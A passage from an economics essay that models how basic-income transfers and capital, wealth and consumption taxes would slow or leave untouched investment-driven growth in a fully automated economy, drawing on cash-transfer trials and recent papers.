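Growth would stay far above 30% a year if a poverty-line income were indexed, but not if the whole wage bill were. If the payments were fixed instead, even replacing all wages would delay growth by less than two years.

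The delays are this short because the calculation unrealistically assumes that owners consume nothing. Suppose they consume a fifth of net output, and the government replaces all lost wages and raises the payments by 2% a year, as in Tabarrok's calculation. The economy then grows by only 8% in its first year instead of 33%, and it runs about four years behind where it would be without the payments. When the transfer takes most of net output, even moderate spending by owners uses up much of what is left to invest.

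### When the floor itself rises

Few governments would freeze a payment for long while output doubled every year. Suppose the floor grows at a constant rate *γ* (gamma), so that its cost after *t* years is *C*₀ × *e*^(*γt*). The machines set aside for it must then be numerous enough to cover today's payments and also to multiply at the rate *γ*. That takes *C*₀/(g* − *γ*) of capital. Growth can take off only if the economy starts with more than this, which means

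*c* < 1 − *γ*/g*

where *c* is again the floor's share of net output at the start. If *c* is exactly at the limit, the whole economy grows at the rate *γ* and never any faster. If *c* is above it, the floor eventually takes all net output and the capital stock begins to shrink.

With g* at 0.788, a floor that starts at 80% of net output and rises by 10% a year delays growth by about three years, compared with two for a constant floor. If the floor rises by 20% a year, the limit on its starting level is 77%, so 80% is too high. The economy then grows slowly for nearly three years, after which the floor takes everything the machines produce beyond what is needed to replace them. The government would presumably cut the floor before then, but people who depended on the payments would have good reason to resist.

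A low income floor leaves much more output to reinvest. Paying every resident the poverty-line income for a single person would initially take 21% of net output. If the payment rose by 35% a year, each person would receive about $320,000 a year after ten years, at today's prices, and economic growth would be delayed by only about six months.

That generous result depends heavily on g*. If the economy ran on solar power and g* were 0.45, the same rising payment would delay growth by more than two years. If mining needed ten times as much capital and g* were 0.32, growth would never take off. A government that did not yet know how fast its economy could grow would be safer promising a modest payment, with increases tied to actual output.

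### Why the first years matter most

A fixed floor takes its largest share of output at the beginning. In the example where it takes 80% of initial net output, people reinvest only 20% at first. They reinvest 55% after two years and 93% after five, although the payments have not changed. Early diversion also reduces future output more, because the machines that people didn't build would have had longer to multiply. At the maximum growth rate, a machine built today becomes 51 machines in five years.

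Starting the same floor two years later would cut the delay from about two years to about three months. But people would probably have just lost their wages in those two years, so most could not wait unless they had savings.

Part 2 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a reason to think early claims would do less harm than this. Hospitals and shops can't readily switch to making steel, so his model of the transition starts from today's US economy and follows 71 industries as those that produce capital goods expand.

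Binder holds total consumption at its present level. This resembles a fixed floor for the whole country, although the model doesn't cover how consumption is divided among people. He tracks energy output because everything else depends on it and because power generation is slow to expand. If plants keep their current operating hours, energy output takes a little over four years to double. With emergency utilization it takes 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise that to about four. The second doubling is much quicker because the economy has mostly finished retooling by then.

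With emergency utilization and no construction delays, energy output reaches eight times its starting level after 4.9 years. If output grew at that model's maximum rate from the first day, this would take 2.9 years. Retooling and protecting today's living standards therefore together add about two years, and some of that time would still be needed for retooling even if people consumed less.

In other runs Binder fixes the share of GDP that goes to investment, as long as consumption stays at or above today's level. Investing more than about 70% does not speed up the transition, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Cutting the share to 50% delays the first doubling of energy output only from 2.4 to 2.6 years, a far smaller slowdown than the simple formula would predict. At 30% the doubling takes 3.8 years.

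In the first two or three years, people could consume a good deal of output that has no use in building machines. Nursing care would use little that robot factories need, but new houses and air conditioning would take construction crews and electricity that the factories also need. Binder assumes that people buy more of everything in today's proportions, so his results would be too optimistic if recipients mostly wanted better housing.

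### Which way the claims would drift

The official US poverty line is updated each year for the rise in consumer prices (HHS 2026), so it does not rise with average incomes. The European Union's main poverty line is 60% of each country's median income. If everyone's real income doubled, the US line would halve relative to output, while the EU line would stay the same relative to output.

People's expectations will probably be closer to the European measure. Someone who can afford food and a small flat may still feel poor if the neighbours have private aircraft, and may be poor in practice if they bid up the price of land. Claims also seem to grow with income. OECD countries are several times richer than they were in the 1960s, and their average tax take reached a record share of GDP in 2024. Most of this evidence comes from societies that needed their workers, though, so it may be a poor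 guide to what people without wages could obtain.

Services that people insist on getting from other people could push claims up further. If patients want human nurses, nurses' pay will tend to rise with their patients' incomes, and care will take a growing share of the budget even if nobody gets more care. But this spending would reduce investment by less than the amount spent, because an hour of a nurse's time uses few machines, and the money reduces investment only when the nurse spends it on things that machines make.

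The eventual size of such spending is uncertain. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share will probably approach zero eventually. It adds that the share could instead settle very low, perhaps below 5%, or stay higher only because a few top entertainers earned enormous sums. Wages would not support most people in either case.

Satiation works in the other direction. If the economy became 100 times larger and the poverty-line payment kept its 21% share of net output, every resident would receive about $1.6 million a year. Many people would struggle to spend that on themselves, and whatever they saved could go into new machines. Voters might also lose interest in further increases long before payments reached that level.

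Satiation would start to limit claims on output only after a large expansion, when a fixed floor would cost little anyway. In the first few years, most people would have much less than they wanted and good reason to compare themselves with the owners of machines. Claims would probably rise fastest in those years, when they would also do the most damage to growth.

### Indexation and Amodei's proposal

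People who care mainly about inequality tend to favour indexing a basic income. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey of policies for an economy where machines do all essential work, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that a basic income fixed in nominal terms would soon become irrelevant. They consider tying it to total output, disposable income or the capital stock. They conclude that if capital taxes fund it, lasting redistribution requires indexing it to total capital income.

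They argue that as machines take over work, capital's share of income approaches 100%, so the distribution of capital income comes to determine the distribution of all income. A fixed payment becomes a negligible share of total income, while a payment that grows with capital income keeps narrowing the income gap. An alternative is universal basic capital, which gives everyone an ownership stake whose income grows with the economy without an indexing rule.

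The argument about inequality is correct, and the growth arithmetic does not contradict it. After a hundredfold expansion, the fixed poverty-line payment would be 0.2% of net output, which would do almost nothing about inequality even if it still paid for a decent life. An indexed transfer is effective because it stays a constant share of income, but for the same reason its effect on growth is permanent. Growiec and colleagues cannot estimate the size of that effect because they deliberately leave saving decisions out of their framework. They do predict that owners would lobby for a basic income that grew more slowly than capital income.

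A law could also index payments partially, for example by raising them at half the growth rate of output. Payments would then gradually fall as a share of output and growth would recover, while recipients still became much richer. Compared with a fixed floor, growth would be delayed longer, and inequality would still widen, but more slowly.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Dario Amodei proposes a basic income without choosing between these options. He starts with better statistics on job losses and incentives to keep people employed, such as wage insurance and tax breaks for companies that avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces demand for labour on a large scale, he expects many people to need long-term income support. He suggests a universal basic income financed by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and mentions universal capital accounts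 as another possibility.

Amodei suspects that powerful AI could make growth so rapid and robust that the main difficulty would be sharing it, and he expects fast growth to create the tax base needed to do so. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanies the essay, proposes responses for three levels of unemployment: about 5%, about 10%, and an unprecedented level. Only the response to the highest level includes replacing income for a large share of the workforce, possibly through a basic income, public investment funds or shares in companies.

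The tax-base argument is strong for later years. At 30% growth with no labour income, full compensation would take about 5% of GDP after a decade by Tabarrok's formula. The argument is much weaker for the first year, when the same compensation would take 47%. Waiting for unprecedented unemployment could mean that the largest payments begin at that point. Amodei gives no amount for the basic income and no rule for raising it. A fixed payment at the poverty line might set the economy back a few months, while a promise to match everyone's old wages with a constant share of output could permanently keep growth below 30% a year.

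## How much investment a transfer displaces

The claims in the last section are the amounts people would receive. Transfers usually reduce investment by less than that, because taxpayers would have consumed part of the money and recipients may save some of it.

Suppose that for each dollar transferred, the recipient consumes an additional *r* and the payer consumes *p* less. Total consumption rises by the difference. If the economy is already producing as much as it can, investment falls by the same amount:

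displacement per dollar = *r* − *p*

In the earlier example of a 30-unit tax, the owners cut their spending by 10 units, so *p* was one third. Recipients spent everything, so *r* was 1, and two thirds of the tax came out of investment.

The table applies the rule to an economy with g* = 0.788 whose owners reinvest 80% of net output, so it grows by 88% a year. The government then pays every resident the single-person poverty-line income and keeps the payments at 21% of net output.

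| Recipients spend | Payers would have spent | Investment displaced, share of net output | Reinvested share | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 21% | 59% | 59% |
| 100% | 20% | 17% | 63% | 65% |
| 80% | 20% | 13% | 67% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 4% | 76% | 82% |
| 60% | 60% | none | 80% | 88% |
| 50% | 70% | −4% | 84% | 94% |

In the last row, the transfer speeds up growth because it moves money from people who would have consumed most of it to people who save half.

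Spending rates matter more when the transfer is larger. Suppose the government replaced all lost wages with a transfer equal to 72% of net output, and payers would otherwise have spent 20% of that money. Growth would be 19% a year if recipients spent everything and 34% if they saved a fifth, so a modest change in how much recipients saved would decide whether growth was still explosive.

Both rates apply to the additional dollar. An owner who consumes a fifth of her income might cut her consumption by much less than a fifth of a tax, since she could keep her houses and buy fewer robots. The rule also leaves out how a tax changes her incentive to save, which depends on the kind of tax.

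### What recipients do with the money

Low-income Americans seem to consume most of the transfers they receive. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that OpenResearch ran with two non-profits in Illinois and Texas. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 randomly chosen people received $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. All were aged 21 to 40, with household incomes below three times the poverty line.

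According to surveys, recipients spent $310 of the additional $950 a month, more than half of it on food, rent and transport. They also earned $210 less than the control group. They saved about $30 more, but borrowed about $60 more as well. That leaves 47 cents of every dollar unexplained. If all of it was spending that the surveys missed, recipients consumed 81 cents of each dollar. If their net worth instead rose by $5,000, close to the largest increase consistent with the data, they consumed 65 cents.

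People without wages can't respond to a transfer by working less. Recipients in the trial used about 22 cents of each dollar to work less, and they consumed between five sixths and all of the remaining 78 cents. They also knew when the payments would end, which gave them a reason to save that a permanent income would not.

A trial in Compton, California, suggests the opposite. It gave 698 randomly chosen low-income households an average of $500 a month for two years, while 1,402 other households received nothing (Stanford 2025). Jain Family Institute's *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* reports that 18 months of payments lowered both household spending and income from other sources, and that recipients seem to have paid down debt. Taken literally, these results put *r* below zero. It is hard to believe that *r* would stay there, because a household can repay a given debt only once,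 and the OpenResearch trial shows how much spending a survey can miss. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that *r* always equals 1.

Alaska offers a closer parallel to a universal basic income, since its oil fund pays a yearly dividend to rich and poor residents alike. *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (Küng 2020) finds that households spent 25% of the dividend on services and non-durable goods within three months. An earlier draft by the same economist, *Explaining Consumption Excess Sensitivity with Near-Rationality* (Kueng 2015), put that share at 30%, and the share for all spending at 70%. Previous research had found no spending response, which *Revisiting the Response of Household Spending to the Alaska Permanent Fund* (Kueng 2015) attributes mostly to survey respondents who misreported their incomes.

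Surprisingly, high-income households with plenty of cash spent the largest share of the dividend, more than half. Well-off people would therefore not necessarily save a universal payment. These figures probably understate how much Alaskans eventually consume, because they include only the jump in spending when the money arrives. They miss any spending in advance, such as when someone who knows that a dividend is coming in October spends it in August.

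*MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets* (Fagereng, Holm and Natvik, 2021) uses Norwegian tax and wealth records to estimate that lottery winners spent about half of a prize in the calendar year they won it and about 90% within five years. The first-year estimate ranges from 35% to 71% depending on how a few extreme cases are treated. Winners of less than about $2,000 tended to spend it all in the first year, whereas winners of more than about $8,000 spent a little under half. People with more cash in the bank also spent less.

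American lottery winners appear to be more patient. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) finds that they keep most of a prize for later years. For each dollar of the prize that a household allots to a given year, its consumption rises by about 60 cents and its earnings fall by about 50 cents, with lower taxes making up the difference.

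The missing 40 cents went on free time, so this does not imply a saving rate of 40%. A household with no wages to give up would have to consume that money or save it. It would presumably consume nearly all of it, since the calculation covers only money that people had already decided to use that year.

For a permanent income paid to people with no other income, the best guess for *r* seems to be between 0.8 and 1. A single grant of the same value would displace less investment in the early years, when investment matters most, because people spend a large windfall gradually.

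### What the payers would have spent

The evidence on payers is weaker. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* describes research finding that the top 10% of American earners save a share of their income 10 to 20 percentage points higher than everyone else does. Even with that large difference, rich people still consume a good part of their income.

Much of the saving by wealthy households also happens without any decision on their part, as assets they already own rise in value. Van Langenhove (2025), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, followed the same households over time and found that capital gains make up more than 80% of saving by the wealthiest tenth. *Do the Rich Really Save More*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, finds that the ratio of wealth to lifetime earnings, excluding accumulated capital gains, is roughly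 the same for most of the population and higher only for the top tenth.

When a company keeps its profits and builds a factory, its shares become more valuable, and this capital gain is in effect saving by its shareholders. But share prices can also rise when nobody has built anything, so the household figures don't show how much machinery a tax on the rich would displace. The value of *p* could be close to zero if the tax fell on profits that a company was about to reinvest, and well above a half if it fell on dividends that a family lived on.

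In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas assumes that owners spend 20 cents of an additional dollar and workers spend 90. These numbers are illustrative but consistent with the evidence, and they imply that each dollar transferred from owners to workers displaces 70 cents of investment.

Displacement would probably rise over time. Trammell and Patel point out that once nearly all income comes from capital, whoever keeps saving the most ends up with most of the income, whatever their reasons for saving. Suppose people who reinvest 90% of their income own half the capital, and people who reinvest 50% own the other half. With g* at 0.788, the first group would have 23 times as much capital as the second after ten years, and owners as a group would consume 12% of their income, down from 30%. If owners responded to a tax by cutting consumption and investment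 in proportion, and recipients spent everything they received, each dollar transferred would then displace 88 cents of investment, up from 70 cents at the start.

### Saving when capital returns 50% a year

The people in all these studies could earn perhaps a few per cent a year on their savings. In a fully automated economy the return might be 50% a year or more, and $1,000 invested at 50% becomes about $7,600 in five years. People might well save more at that return, but no existing experiment tests this.

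In the Ramsey model, a household that lives off capital with a return *R* reinvests a share (*R* − *ρ*)/(*θR*) of its income, where *ρ* is the discount rate and *θ* is how quickly additional consumption loses its value. With *ρ* at 2%, raising the return from 5% to 50% raises that share from 60% to 96% if *θ* is 1, and from 30% to 48% if *θ* is 2. The share stays below 1/*θ* however high the return.

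How much recipients save depends on the form of the transfer. In this model, someone who expects a fixed payment for life and can invest at the same return as the owners would save the same share of it as they do. If the owners also treat the tax as a fixed bill they can't avoid, *r* equals *p* and the transfer displaces no investment. Someone who expects an indexed payment that grows as fast as the economy should instead consume all of it, because they will be far richer in a few years without saving. They would even borrow if a bank allowed it.

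This gives fixed floors another advantage over indexed transfers, though probably a smaller one in practice than in the model. A family on a poverty-line income cannot save half of it, however high the return. At the start of the OpenResearch trial, fewer than 40% of participants could have paid an unexpected $400 bill, and the median household had about $800 in financial assets. Small savers may also earn much lower returns than the owners of private robot companies.

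The trial also gives weak evidence about how poor households respond to high returns. Credit cards charged roughly 15 to 20% a year at the time, so anyone who carried a balance could have earned that much, without risk, by paying it off. Each recipient got about $34,000 more than a member of the control group over the three years, yet Bartik and colleagues can rule out an average fall in card balances of more than $140. People who needed a better flat or a working car may have had very good reasons to spend the money on those instead. Still, the result suggests that a high return alone is not enough to make poor households save.

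### When the government spends the money itself

A government can also buy things instead of handing out cash. If it invests a fraction *v* of the revenue in assets that help build more machines, each dollar of tax displaces 1 − *v* − *p* dollars of investment. The reinvested share stays the same if the government invests the same fraction of the revenue as the taxpayers would have, and rises if it invests more.

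OECD governments are far from that today. They spend a little over 40% of GDP, but only about 3 to 4% of GDP goes to public investment, such as roads, buildings and equipment. Public consumption is roughly a fifth of GDP, and pensions, other benefits and debt interest make up most of the rest. Defence takes around 2 to 3% of GDP and public research budgets less than 1%, and the official accounts count both partly as consumption and partly as investment.

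The next table uses the earlier example of an economy that, without a tax, reinvests 80 of its 100 units of net output. The government now taxes away 30 units, 10 of which owners would have consumed.

| Share of the tax that the government invests | Reinvested share | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 8%, about the OECD share | 62% | 64% |
| Two thirds | 80% | 88% |
| All of it | 90% | 103% |

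The table assumes that a publicly built power station is as productive as a private one. If half the public projects were useless, growth would be 81% a year even if the government invested all the tax revenue, compared with 88% without the tax. But some public investment could easily be worth more than private investment, particularly if a lack of power lines or land rights is holding up private factories.

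Official categories would also become misleading, most clearly for schooling. Today schooling makes workers more productive, so economists often treat it as investment, even though the national accounts count teachers' pay as consumption. Once machines do the work, education may still be one of the best things a society can spend money on, but it will no longer add much to output, so analyses of growth would have to treat it as consumption.

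Weapons have the opposite problem, because the accounts record a new warship as investment even though it doesn't build anything. A military build-up could therefore raise measured investment while slowing growth, so the growth formula should count warships and missiles as consumption. Most NATO members agreed in 2025 to raise core defence spending to 3.5% of GDP by 2035, and countries whose rivals could double their industry every year or two might want to spend far more. Part of that spending would be less wasteful than it looks, since a drone factory can switch to civilian robots and an undefended economy may lose its capital.

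Research can increase growth by raising the maximum growth rate, g*. Growth equals the share of net output reinvested times this maximum (g = s × g*), so in an economy reinvesting 60%, a research programme that takes 1% of net output out of reinvestment lowers growth by one sixtieth. The programme raises growth overall if it increases g* by more than about 1.7%, from 0.788 to just over 0.801. Better robots or cheaper solar panels could plausibly do that, so a government might raise growth more by moving a little money from consumption into research than by any realistic change in its transfers. The gain is much less certain than the cost, and private firms would already be doing the most profitable research.

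### When only the young save

So far, transfers have moved money from people who save to people who spend. Some economists have argued that automation could reverse this, so that transfers would increase investment.

The argument comes from overlapping-generations models. In the simplest version, people work and save part of their wages when young, then live on those savings when old and leave no inheritance. All new capital must therefore come from wages, so if automation reduces wages, the young save less and the capital stock shrinks.

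Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff used such a model in their 2012 paper *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*. In the model, machines replace young, unskilled workers and benefit older people, who have skills and own capital. Each generation can then end up poorer than the last, even though technology has improved. A government can prevent this by taxing the older people who benefit and giving the money to the young.

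*Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and co-authors including Sachs and Kotlikoff, describes a similar process in software. As Imas explains it, when code starts to last longer, demand for programmers rises at first, and so do their wages and savings. But old code accumulates and competes with them until most of the remaining work is maintenance. Programmers then move to jobs that machines can't do, which lowers wages there too. In one simulation, where the young save little, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. Wages fall by 25% and the capital stock by 65%. In a second simulation, where the young save much more, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

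Emanuel Gasteiger and Klaus Prettner took the argument closest to full automation in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* (2022). In their model, robots remove the shortage of workers, which would make growth self-sustaining in an AK economy. But growth never takes off, because investment comes only from wages and robots keep wages low. A tax on robots can raise income per person but cannot start lasting growth.

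These results follow from the displacement rule. If the old consume everything, *p* is 1, and if the young save half of what they receive, *r* is 0.5. Each dollar transferred from old to young then adds 50 cents to investment. The case for transfers therefore depends on whether the owners of capital are the people who consume most.

There is good reason to doubt that old people spend all of each additional dollar. Among the Norwegian lottery winners, those over 63 spent about 15 cents less of each dollar in the first year than those under 39. To reproduce this pattern in a model, Fagereng and colleagues had to assume that people want to leave bequests and care more about doing so as they get richer. Bequests weaken the overlapping-generations result. If the old pass on half of each additional dollar, *p* falls to 0.5 and a transfer to young people who save half has no effect on investment.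 If the old pass on 80%, the transfer displaces 30 cents of investment per dollar.

The model's periods, which each last 30 to 40 years, are also implausibly long for explosive growth. An economy that doubled every 13 months would double about 27 times in 30 years, if resources allowed it, and the same owners could reinvest their profits throughout without waiting for a new generation of workers to buy their machines.

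Public saving would also remove the problem, because a government fund that owned capital and reinvested most of the income could maintain investment even if private owners consumed all of their income. The models are still useful as a warning that reinvestment can depend on who receives the income from machines. If much of it went to retired people who wanted to spend it in their lifetimes, reinvestment might be low even without transfers.

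*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, July 2026) gets a similar result without assuming short lives. Its households plan for an unlimited future but can't insure themselves against losing their skills. In the model, automation lowers the long-run capital stock when it replaces many low-skilled workers, makes retraining harder and concentrates its profits among few people. It raises the capital stock when the productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader.

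The pessimistic case relies heavily on the assumption that automation makes existing equipment obsolete. At the level of automation that firms choose, capital wears out or loses its usefulness about three times as fast as before. Bayraktar presents the case as a stress test, not a forecast. In the model, a guaranteed income would also reduce some of the saving that people do as a precaution, because it would remove much of their fear of losing their income.

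### When firms run short of customers

Another argument for transfers is that the economy may not be producing all it can. If people without wages stop buying things, firms may leave machines idle and have no reason to order more. Transfers would then increase both consumption and investment.

Imas illustrates this with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants no more than 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income. The machines could produce 10,000 units, but the owners want only 200, so output collapses despite the improved technology.

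He then puts numbers on the argument. Some consumption doesn't depend on current income, and the rest is a fraction *m* of income, averaged over workers and owners. If firms produce only what consumers buy,

output = baseline consumption/(1 − *m*)

Before automation, workers receive 60% of income and owners receive 40%. Workers spend 90 cents of an additional dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so *m*, the average share of an additional dollar that is spent, is 0.62. With baseline consumption of 38, output is 100. Automation cuts labour's share to 5%, which lowers *m* to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise baseline consumption only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output therefore falls to 52.

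If the government gave workers enough to restore their 60% share of income, *m* would return to 0.62 and output would rise from 52 to 105. The owners' income would fall by only about 8 units, from 95% of 52 to 40% of 105, while everyone else would gain about 60.

But this version leaves out investment, so the money that owners don't spend disappears. Imas's second version adds investment. Keeping output at 100 would then require investment to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%, which he considers unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. If interest rates can't fall far enough to encourage that much investment, output drops to about 37.

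Full automation would supply those profitable investments. In Binder's main estimate, a dollar of machines produces 79 cents' worth of additional machines a year. The difficulty in Imas' model arises when firms would use all available savings only at an interest rate below the lowest possible one, which is usually around zero. Returns anywhere near 79% are far above that limit. Firms in such an economy would sell mainly to other firms, with mines selling to steel mills, steel mills to robot factories and robot factories to mines.

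The remaining question is whether machines can keep buying from each other if nobody wants what they could eventually produce. Binder's number measures how fast the machines could physically reproduce, not whether their owners would want them to. An owner who wants only fish and coconuts has no use for a second robot factory, but there is plenty of use for one if the owner wants political influence, a longer life, a space programme or protection from a rival, or simply likes being richer.

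Even a small group of owners who reinvest everything would keep investment going. Suppose they hold just 1% of the capital, while everyone else is satisfied and keeps the same number of machines. With g* at 0.788, the group would own half the capital in less than six years. They could expand even faster by renting the others' idle machines. A permanent shortage of demand would therefore require either that nearly every owner be satisfied or that some law or monopoly stop the rest from expanding.

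Imas concludes that AI probably won't make the economy shrink, because people have kept finding new things to want and governments would probably act before output fell very far. But he expects weak demand to hold growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

Transfers seem most likely to displace little investment during the transition, when they would mostly put idle capacity to use. A sudden loss of wages could leave restaurants, hotels and furniture shops empty while the industries that make machines were already working at full capacity. Binder's transition model also suggests this, since investing more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the transition. Transfers would displace more investment once the economy had retooled and could turn almost any resource into machines.

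Many growth models can't help settle this because they rule out a demand shortage by assumption. For example, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates taxes and a basic income in an automating economy, but assumes that the economy always produces its full potential and invests whatever people don't consume. The AK model makes the same assumption, so the growth rates in the tables above are not evidence that demand would be sufficient.

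### The AI Layoff Trap

Lost customers could also distort how much firms automate. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms would keep replacing workers if they could all see that doing so was destroying their own market.

Suppose a job costs $1 in wages and AI can do it for 30 cents. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of what a dismissed worker loses. Each dismissal then saves the employer 70 cents and costs the industry 35 cents in sales. In an industry of seven equal firms, the employer bears 5 cents of that loss and its rivals bear 30. Each firm therefore automates more than the firms would jointly choose, and with these numbers, firms in a very competitive industry automate twice as much.

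Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a basic income would not solve the problem. It gives the industry the same extra sales whether or not a particular firm dismisses a particular worker, so it raises profits without changing the firm's decision. A tax on profits doesn't change that decision either, because it takes the same fraction of the gain from every choice. Retraining workers and giving them shares in their companies help somewhat. Only a tax on each automated job, equal to the losses it causes other firms, removes the distortion completely.

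The model explains well why firms might not hold back from automating, but it only weakly supports the claim that transfers raise investment. It has no stock of capital that grows over time. In its basic version output is also fixed, so a fall in spending only lowers prices. Its measure of workers' losses counts their wages but not the benefit of cheaper goods to them and everyone else, so it probably exaggerates the harm. In extensions that let AI raise output and owners spend some of their profits, firms still automate too much.

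The trap also exists only during the transition, because a fully automated economy has no workers left to dismiss. The model implies that a basic income during this period would not change the pace of automation if the number of firms stayed the same. If higher profits attracted new firms, each firm would bear a smaller share of the lost sales, and automation would speed up slightly.

### Transfers as protection for owners

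Owners might also invest more if transfers made their property safer. People with no income or prospects have little to lose by revolting, and an owner who expects to lose everything next year has little reason to build a factory.

The Ramsey formula can show how much investment might rise if a transfer removed the risk of expropriation. A constant yearly risk of losing everything adds to the discount rate. With g* at 0.788, *θ* at 1.35 and a discount rate of 2%, the owner reinvests 72% of net output. A 10% yearly risk of expropriation lowers that to 63%. A transfer that removed the risk could therefore displace investment worth up to about 9% of net output without making growth slower than it would be with no transfer.

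A poverty-line income for every household would cost 13% of net output. If recipients spent 80% of it and payers would have spent 20%, it would displace investment equal to just under 8% of net output, which is less than removing the danger would be worth. The more generous version, which gives every resident the single-person amount, would displace nearly 13%, more than removing the danger would be worth. At a risk of 2% a year, removing the danger would be worth less than 2% of net output, far less than either payment would displace.

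Some evidence links inequality, unrest and investment. Alberto Alesina and Roberto Perotti compared 71 countries between 1960 and 1985 and found that more unequal countries were less politically stable and invested less. Such comparisons can't easily separate the effect of inequality from that of other differences between countries. The data also come from a period when governments needed soldiers and factories needed workers, so the findings may not apply to a fully automated economy.

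The argument also gives owners a reason to pay only as long as recipients could credibly threaten them. If automated police could reduce the risk of expropriation to almost nothing for 3% of net output, owners who cared only about their property would prefer that to even the smaller basic income, which displaces more than twice as much investment.

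## Which taxes slow investment and which do not

The displacement rule takes people's saving habits as given. A tax can also change those habits by lowering the return on saving, and some taxes do this much more than others. Two taxes that raise the same revenue can therefore leave an economy growing at very different rates.

### A tax on capital income

Without taxes, the Ramsey household saves until the return on capital, *r*, equals its discount rate *ρ* plus *θg*. In an AK economy that return is the maximum growth rate, g*. If the government takes a fraction *τ* (tau) of capital income, the household keeps only (1 − *τ*)*r*, so the condition becomes

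(1 − *τ*)*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

which gives a growth rate of

*g* = ((1 − *τ*)*r* − *ρ*)/*θ*

The table is based on a return of 0.788, a discount rate of 4%, and the assumption that the revenue goes to people without capital, who consume all of it. A 21% tax would raise enough to pay every US resident the single-person poverty-line income.

| Tax on capital income | Growth with *θ* = 1 | Growth with *θ* = 2 |
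|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 (111% a year) | 0.374 (45% a year) |
| 21% | 0.583 (79% a year) | 0.291 (34% a year) |
| 50% | 0.354 (42% a year) | 0.177 (19% a year) |

A 50% tax cuts the growth rate by 53% in both columns. Growth falls by slightly more than half because the tax halves the return but does not change how impatient the household is.

With *θ* at 1, owners consume 5% of net output with or without the tax, so all the revenue comes out of investment. With *θ* at 2, they cut their consumption from 53% of net output to 28%, so only half comes out of investment. But they were investing much less to begin with, so growth falls by the same proportion in both cases.

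Growth stays explosive up to a tax rate of 62% in the first case and 28% in the second. If the economy had to run on solar power and could earn only 0.45 a year, the limit would be 33% even with *θ* at 1.

A capital income tax does this much damage because it taxes the same savings again every year. At a return of 0.788 a year, a dollar grows to about $2,640 in ten years without the tax and to $51 with a 50% tax. The tax takes 98% of what the saver could have bought. At a return of 5%, the same tax would take 22%.

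Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) argues that workers would ultimately pay for such a tax. If savers insist on a certain return, they build less capital until its scarcity pushes the pre-tax return back up. Workers then have less equipment and earn less. A worldwide tax would not prevent this, because people could still avoid it by saving less. This is a serious objection while production needs workers. Under full automation, however, having fewer machines does not raise the return on each one, and there are hardly any wages left to cut. The tax instead lowers the return owners keep and harms everyone else by slowing growth.

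### A wealth tax at very high returns

A yearly wealth tax of *w* is equivalent to a capital income tax of *w*/*r*, so its effect depends on the return.

| Yearly wealth tax | Equivalent income tax at a 5% return | Equivalent income tax at an 80% return |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 100% | 6.25% |
| 40% | 800% | 50% |

A 5% wealth tax would take an investor's whole return today but would hardly slow a fully automated economy. It would also raise little relative to output. Paying every resident the single-person poverty-line income would require a wealth tax of about 17% a year, which is equivalent to a 21% income tax.

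Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital to keep the largest fortunes from growing faster than average wealth. If the largest fortunes grew at 0.75 a year and average wealth at 0.60, their owners would have to pay about 15 percentage points more of their wealth in tax each year than everyone else. Much of that wealth might be in private companies whose technology outsiders find hard to value, so an income tax could be easier to collect.

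### Why a flat consumption tax leaves saving alone

Suppose the government adds a 100% tax to everything people buy for their own consumption. Someone with $200 can buy goods worth $100 before tax. If she invests the $200 for a year at 0.788, she has $440 and can buy goods worth $220. By waiting, she gets 2.2 times as much, as she would without the tax. A 50% capital income tax would reduce this to about 1.5 times.

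Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove that a constant consumption tax does not slow investment in a model where people own different amounts of capital and the government pays everyone the same amount. A household compares the value of spending a dollar this year with the value of spending it, plus interest, next year. The consumption tax reduces both values by the same factor, so it doesn't change the household's choice. A capital income tax reduces only the interest, which makes saving less attractive.

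In an economy without wages, a consumption tax works like a one-time levy on existing wealth. The equivalent levy rate is *t*/(1 + *t*), where *t* is the consumption tax rate, so a 100% tax is like taking half of everyone's capital. Owners can't escape the tax by saving less, because they pay it whenever they spend.

Korinek and Lockwood prove in their Proposition 1 that a government can replace any tax on the normal return to capital, which is the return an investor needs in order to invest, with a higher consumption tax and make some people better off without making anyone worse off. The proof assumes that wealth doesn't change how people spread their consumption over time, that differences in earning ability stay constant, and that everyone can borrow freely. The first assumption fails if the very rich run out of things to buy, and the last fails because most people without wages or assets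 can't borrow freely.

Proposition 4 applies the idea to an AK economy. After the tax and the equal payment, each person consumes

(own spending)/(1 + *t*) + (average consumption) × *t*/(1 + *t*)

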